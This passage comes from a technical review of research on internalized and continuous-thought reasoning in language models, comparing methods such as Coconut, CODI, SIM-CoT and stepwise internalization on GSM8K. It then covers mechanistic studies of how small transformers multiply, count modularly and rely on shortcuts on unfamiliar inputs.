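Here M is the number of layers and h_l is the hidden state at layer l. Only the student's side receives gradients from this loss. The idea is that the hidden states at the colon already reflect everything the teacher has written, so a student that matches them has done equivalent work. Without this loss, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. The team also had to cut the last step from the teacher's chain, because the teacher could copy the answer from that step, which left little reasoning in the hidden states at the colon to pass on. With the last step included, accuracy was 31.7%.

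**SIM-CoT** (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses an instability in Coconut. When the team raised Coconut's number of thoughts to five, accuracy fell to 12.5%, and the thoughts became nearly identical vectors that encoded numbers but not operations such as plus and minus. During training, SIM-CoT adds a second network that receives one thought at a time and has to write out the corresponding step, which forces each thought to contain that step's information. The second network is removed after training, so it adds no computation when the model is used. SIM-CoT can be added to either Coconut or CODI.

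All three papers trained GPT-2 on GSM8K-Aug. The stepwise internalization scores all come from the 2024 paper, and the CODI paper also took its Coconut score from the original Coconut paper.

| GPT-2 on GSM8K | Coconut paper | CODI paper | SIM-CoT paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CoT | 16.5% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Stepwise internalization | 30.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 34.1% | 36.6% |
| CODI | – | 43.7% | 42.0% |
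| Coconut with SIM-CoT | – | – | 44.8% |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | – | – | 42.6% |
| Explicit CoT | 42.9% | 44.1% | 42.7% |

Wei and colleagues report that SIM-CoT beats explicit CoT by 2.1 points, or about 28 of the 1,319 test problems. The lead shrinks to 0.7 points, or 9 problems, when measured against the explicit CoT score in the CODI paper. Coconut's accuracy varied by about 1.5 points between runs, and CODI with SIM-CoT scored just below explicit CoT, so it is safer to conclude that the best continuous-thought methods match explicit CoT on GPT-2. They also score about 14 points higher than stepwise internalization but need a few extra passes. In the CODI paper's timings, GPT-2 took 0.035 seconds per problem with no CoT, 0.062 with CODI and 0.17 with explicit CoT.

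### Larger models

GPT-2 is a weak model, and matching it is easier than matching a strong one. Phi-3's poor result with stepwise internalization was an early sign of this. For the CODI paper, Shen and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.2 1B and got 19.0%, well below the 30.9% they got without CoT. Coconut helped larger models only a little, raising Llama 3.2 3B from 26.0% to 31.7% and Llama 3 8B from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that long pretraining on text makes it harder for a model to switch to another way of reasoning. Mistral's 13-point gain shows that size alone doesn't determine how much a model benefits.

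CODI and SIM-CoT do better, but Wei and colleagues' results still show a gap at every size:

| GSM8K | No CoT | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | Explicit CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) has the strongest 2026 result at 3B parameters. Its method, LOTUS, puts a block of blank positions for each reasoning step between the question and the answer. The model processes all the blanks at once, several times, starting each run from the hidden states of the previous one. After the last run, it is trained to predict at each blank the exact token that would be there in the written chain. This supervision is almost as direct as in explicit CoT, but the model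 doesn't have to generate the tokens one by one. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B came within one point of explicit CoT and reasoned 2.5 times faster. When the chains were full sentences instead of equations, accuracy was again on par and the reasoning was 6.9 times faster.

On a 1B-parameter model, *Sep-Latent* (2026) reports 56.8% accuracy, against 56.2% for explicit CoT. The lead is only about 8 problems, and the baseline is fairly low, since explicit CoT on the same model scored 58.4% in the SIM-CoT paper and 61.6% in the CODI paper. Claims to have beaten explicit CoT depend heavily on how well each team trained its explicit CoT baseline.

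Most of this work uses grade-school problems, whose chains are short. *CALR* (2026) instead uses MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and reports a score of 55.7% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 32 continuous vectors. An earlier latent method, DLR, scored 39.8% on MATH-500 without reinforcement learning.

Written steps also have an advantage that single answers don't show. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained models with several of these methods and drew 128 answers per question, at a setting that makes word choice fairly random. On Llama 3.2 1B, CODI's first answer was right more often than explicit CoT's (54.6% vs. 50.0%), probably because a random slip in a written step can spoil the answer. But explicit CoT found the right answer at least once in 128 tries on 93.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for CODI. Unlike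 written chains, CODI's continuous thoughts don't vary from one try to the next.

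## What do internalized models compute, and does it hold on unfamiliar inputs?

A model that answers correctly without writing any steps may be doing the steps internally, or it may have learned a different method, perhaps one that only works on problems like those it trained on. Researchers can't tell which from ordinary test scores, because the test problems usually resemble the training problems. They have therefore looked for intermediate results in hidden states, altered computations partway through, and tested models on unusual inputs.

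### Inside a model that multiplies

Bai and colleagues analyzed a small transformer that had learned to multiply two four-digit numbers by stepwise internalization. It was the smallest network in which the method worked, with two layers of four attention heads each. Attention heads collect information from other positions in the sequence. After training on 80,800 problems, the network got every test product right. A network with the same architecture, trained only on answers, got under 1% of products right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct.

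To see what the network has to compute, number the digits of both factors and the product from the right, starting at 0. Each digit of the product comes from a running value:

ĉ_k = Σ_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k−1}

The sum covers the digit products that belong in column k, and r_{k−1} is the carry from the previous column. The last digit of the running value is the digit to write, c_k = ĉ_k mod 10. The rest is the next carry, r_k = ⌊ĉ_k / 10⌋. For 8331 × 5015 = 41779965, the columns are:

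| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running value | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 = 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3×5 + 1×1 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 = 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 = 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 = 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 8×0 + 3×5 = 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×5 = 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The middle digits need the most information. Column 3 uses four products of its own and six more from earlier columns through the carry.

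Two tests show that the internalized model uses this information. In the first, the team changed one digit of a factor at random and measured how much the model's scores for each digit of the product moved, using 1,000 problems for every combination. In the internalized model, but not the directly trained one, the middle digits responded to the earlier digits that should affect them. In the second, probes estimated the running value from the second layer's hidden states, with much smaller errors for the internalized model than for the directly trained one.

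The attention patterns suggest how the model gets there. In the first layer, each head looks at one digit from each factor, and the position where this happens stores information about their product. In the second layer, the heads look back at the positions that hold the products they need. When the model is about to write the third digit (column 2), three of those positions hold the following:

| Position | Digit pairs stored there | In the example |
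|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the second factor, b₀ | a₂ and b₀ | 3×5 |
| Third digit from the right, b₂ | a₁ and b₁; a₀ and b₂ | 3×1; 1×0 |
| First digit of the answer, c₀ | a₁ and b₀; a₀ and b₁ | 3×5; 1×1 |

The first three pairs belong to column 2, and the other two largely determine the carry. The remaining product, a₀b₀, has little effect on this digit, and the team found more than one way the model could obtain it.

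A first-layer attention head outputs a weighted sum of two vectors, one for each digit, αA_i + (1 − α)B_j, rather than storing the digits' product. The possible sums form one cluster for each value of the first digit, and the same pattern repeats inside each cluster for the second digit. This keeps the digit pairs distinct, so later parts of the network can compute the product. The final hidden states represent the ten digits with a few periodic functions (a Fourier code), which puts the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on another parallel to it.

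Unlike the written chains it was trained on, which multiply the whole first number by one digit at a time, the network gathers products column by column. Bai and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering, and they don't report removing a stored pair to see whether the expected digits go wrong.

### What direct training misses

The directly trained network quickly learned columns 0, 1 and 7, and later column 2. It never learned columns 3 to 6, even though nearly all its remaining error came from them. A 12-layer version also failed to learn these columns. Bai and colleagues conclude that training gets stuck in a solution that ignores distant digits, and that small changes to the weights don't lead out of it.

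They tested this explanation by adding a second loss. Two of the second-layer heads each got a simple linear readout, z_k, which had to predict the running value at every column:

L = L_answer + λ · average of (z_k − ĉ_k)²

With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% without seeing a written chain. The extra loss is still a form of intermediate supervision, because the training program calculates the running values and supplies them for every column, though Bai and colleagues describe the result as learning without any supervision from CoT. The experiment shows that the network can learn the computation when it is trained on these intermediate values, but not that training on answers alone is enough.

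The layout of the problem also matters, as Shen, Bubeck and colleagues found with zero-padding in 2023. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distant dependencies come from writing the digits in a single row. It arranges the digit products in a two-dimensional grid instead, where a model that repeats a local rule needs only 321 parameters. However, the grid already pairs up the digits, which the first layer of Bai and colleagues' network had to learn to do.

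### Counting without a layer for each step

Multiplication suits a shallow network because its digit products don't depend on each other. Tsilivis and colleagues studied a task whose written solution is a strict sequence. A modular counter adds one input at a time and keeps only the remainder after division by n:

q_{t+1} = (q_t + σ_{t+1}) mod n

With n = 7, a counter at 5 that receives a 4 moves to 2. The written chain lists every value of the counter, and the answer is its value after the last of 15, 20 or 25 inputs. The main comparison used four-layer transformers and 30 random seeds for each setting. Each run either solved the task or did no better than chance, so the team counted a run as successful if it got more than 95% of test problems right.

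Training on answers alone failed, and explicit CoT worked. Stepwise internalization often worked, but not reliably. In one set of runs on small counters, it succeeded about a third of the time when training removed the steps from the left and never when it removed them from the right. Deng and colleagues had suggested that removal from the right leaves too few positions for the hidden computation. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest instead that it fails because the position where the model has to make its big jump changes at every stage.

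Internalization even succeeded with a single layer, on the smallest counters and with a schedule that makes the written chain skip further ahead at each stage. One layer cannot hold a sequence of 25 dependent steps. It doesn't have to, because the final value is simply

(q₀ + σ₁ + … + σ_T) mod n

A network can add all the inputs in parallel and take the remainder once. Four-layer networks also internalized a task in which the inputs rearrange three objects. The order of the inputs matters in this task, so a network can't solve it with a plain sum.

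The team then compared networks of different shapes at each of three sizes (about 5, 12 and 20 million parameters), on a counter with n = 7 and 25 inputs. Extra width helped more than extra depth. The 25-layer networks, which had a layer available for every step, did poorly.

These results are evidence against Deng and colleagues' "vertical" picture as a general account of implicit CoT. The counters and the multiplication model spread the computation across positions and the width of a layer, instead of giving each step its own layer. The comparison of network shapes is weaker evidence than the one-layer result, since narrow networks with many layers may simply be harder to train.

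Counters with a prime n were harder to internalize. Training succeeded less often for n = 11 and 13 than for n = 14, 15 and 16, even though the larger counters have more possible states. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this is because a composite counter can be split into smaller ones. A counter with n = 15 is equivalent to counters with n = 3 and n = 5 running side by side, and they prove that a transformer can represent it with a width that grows with 3 + 5 rather than 15. This explanation doesn't cover n = 16, which is a power of a single prime and so can't be split this way.

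### The cost on unfamiliar inputs

Tsilivis and colleagues drew every input with equal probability during training, then tested the models on sequences with mostly large inputs. Models that wrote their steps did almost as well as before, but far fewer of the internalized models passed the 95% mark. In individual runs, out-of-distribution accuracy fell as training removed more steps, even while accuracy on familiar sequences recovered. More layers helped when n = 2 but not when n = 3 or 5.

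The range of sums seen in training may explain this. With n = 3 and 25 inputs, each input is 0, 1 or 2, so a training sequence adds up to 25 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. The unusual sequences add up to about 40, which almost never occurs in training. A model that takes the remainder of the whole sum has therefore had little chance to learn the remainder for 40. A model that writes every step only adds two numbers between 0 and 2 at a time, and it has seen all nine combinations many times. Tsilivis and colleagues propose a similar explanation, but they haven't tested it directly.

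They also prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from written steps and then internalize it exactly for every possible input. The proof holds fixed the part of the network that would have to learn the remainder, so it avoids the likely cause of the failures in the experiments. They call this the first such result, although Huang and colleagues published their own parity proof in May 2026.

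In another experiment, the team replaced the gradual schedule with a random mixture of short and long chains, each with a token specifying how long the answer should be. The model could then answer directly or write out the full chain, and it was more accurate on the unusual sequences when it wrote the chain.

### Models that nobody taught to internalize

Two other studies are often cited as evidence that implicit reasoning relies on shortcuts. Their main experiments did not use internalization.

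Yu (2024), in *LLMs Do Not Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning*, took an existing chat model, Qwen2.5-72B, and told it in the prompt to answer immediately. A typical problem was E=8, D=E−5, C=D+2, B=C+5, A=B−1, with the question being the value of A. Probes could read the first value and the final answer from the model's later layers, and the second value to some extent. In five-step problems they found hardly any trace of the third and fourth values. Small changes to the problems also hurt the direct answers:

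| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 steps, direct | 5 steps, direct | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 54% | 100% |
| Equations in reverse order | 71% | 14% | 100% |
| All numbers divided by 10 | 70% | 37% | 100% |

Yu concludes that the model answers from experience instead of working through the steps. The accuracy figures are good evidence that direct answering is fragile. The probes are less conclusive because they covered only the last token of the prompt. The multiplication model stores its intermediate work at earlier positions, where a last-token probe would miss it. Yu also notes that the intermediate values could be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

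Another version of the paper, *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, adds a Mistral model trained by stepwise internalization. In that model, the probes do find the intermediate values, in order from layer to layer. So training explains part of the disagreement, and at least one deep pretrained model seems to compute the steps in order across its layers. Reversing the equations still made the trained model fail.

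In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from random weights on similar problems with one to five steps. They describe no stage with written intermediate results, so this is no-CoT training. Tsilivis and colleagues still cite the paper for its findings on internalized reasoning.

When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the model got 100% on problems of up to five steps. It also got 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step ones, both longer than any it had trained on. To see how, Lin and colleagues used activation patching, which copies hidden states from a run on an altered problem into a run on the original and measures how the answer changes. The important states ran along a diagonal, with later steps in higher layers. Deng and colleagues' 2023 method had imposed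 a similar arrangement. When Lin's team prevented each token from attending to anything before the current step, accuracy collapsed. It recovered quickly once tokens could attend to the previous step's result.

This model therefore reasoned step by step without ever having been shown the steps. Its training set included problems with only one or two steps, which may have served as a natural curriculum. In contrast, the counters that Tsilivis and colleagues failed to train directly had only examples with at least 15 steps.

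When Lin and colleagues shuffled the equations in the training data, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%, and most of the errors came from equations that subtract a variable. In one example, m = 16 − 5, z = 11 − m and b = z + 22, so b is 22. A model that combines the numbers in order, keeping their signs, gets 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44. If the second equation were z = m − 11, the same shortcut would give the right answer. The model solved at least 90% of five-step problems with no subtracted variables, 9 to 20% with one, and about 4% with two.

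More data reduced this weakness but did not remove it. A larger, pretrained GPT-2 trained on far more five-step examples solved over 80% of problems with three subtracted variables, but fewer than half of those with four. Lin and colleagues see this as a basic failure to track variables. The improvement could also mean that models learn a better method when the shortcut fails often enough in training.

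The same pattern appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models, all from 2024, which were only told to answer directly. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. This shows a weakness in those models' direct answers, but it doesn't test how they would perform after stepwise internalization.

These experiments suggest that the training data matter as much as the training method. Direct training can produce step-by-step computation when the problems have a regular layout, and internalization can produce a method that fails outside the usual range of inputs. The term "shortcut" also covers both correct and incorrect methods. Adding all of a counter's inputs at once skips the intermediate values but gives the correct answer for every sequence, provided the network takes the remainder correctly. Ignoring which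 number is subtracted from which is an incorrect method that gives the right answer on only some of the problems.

### Do continuous thoughts hold the steps?

Continuous-thought models have extra passes for carrying out the steps, but they don't always use them that way. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models to multiply a running value by each new input, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. On problems with two or three steps, the intermediate values were readable in the continuous thoughts, and for two-step problems patching showed that the answer depended on them. With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. When the modulus was prime, accuracy dropped sharply and even those were no longer readable. Liang and Pan argue that this is because multiplication can erase information when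 the modulus is composite. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only 5 possible remainders out of 50, so the model can often ignore much of what came before. With a prime modulus, every earlier input still matters. This can't be why prime counters were hard for Tsilivis and colleagues' models, because those counters use addition, which never erases information.
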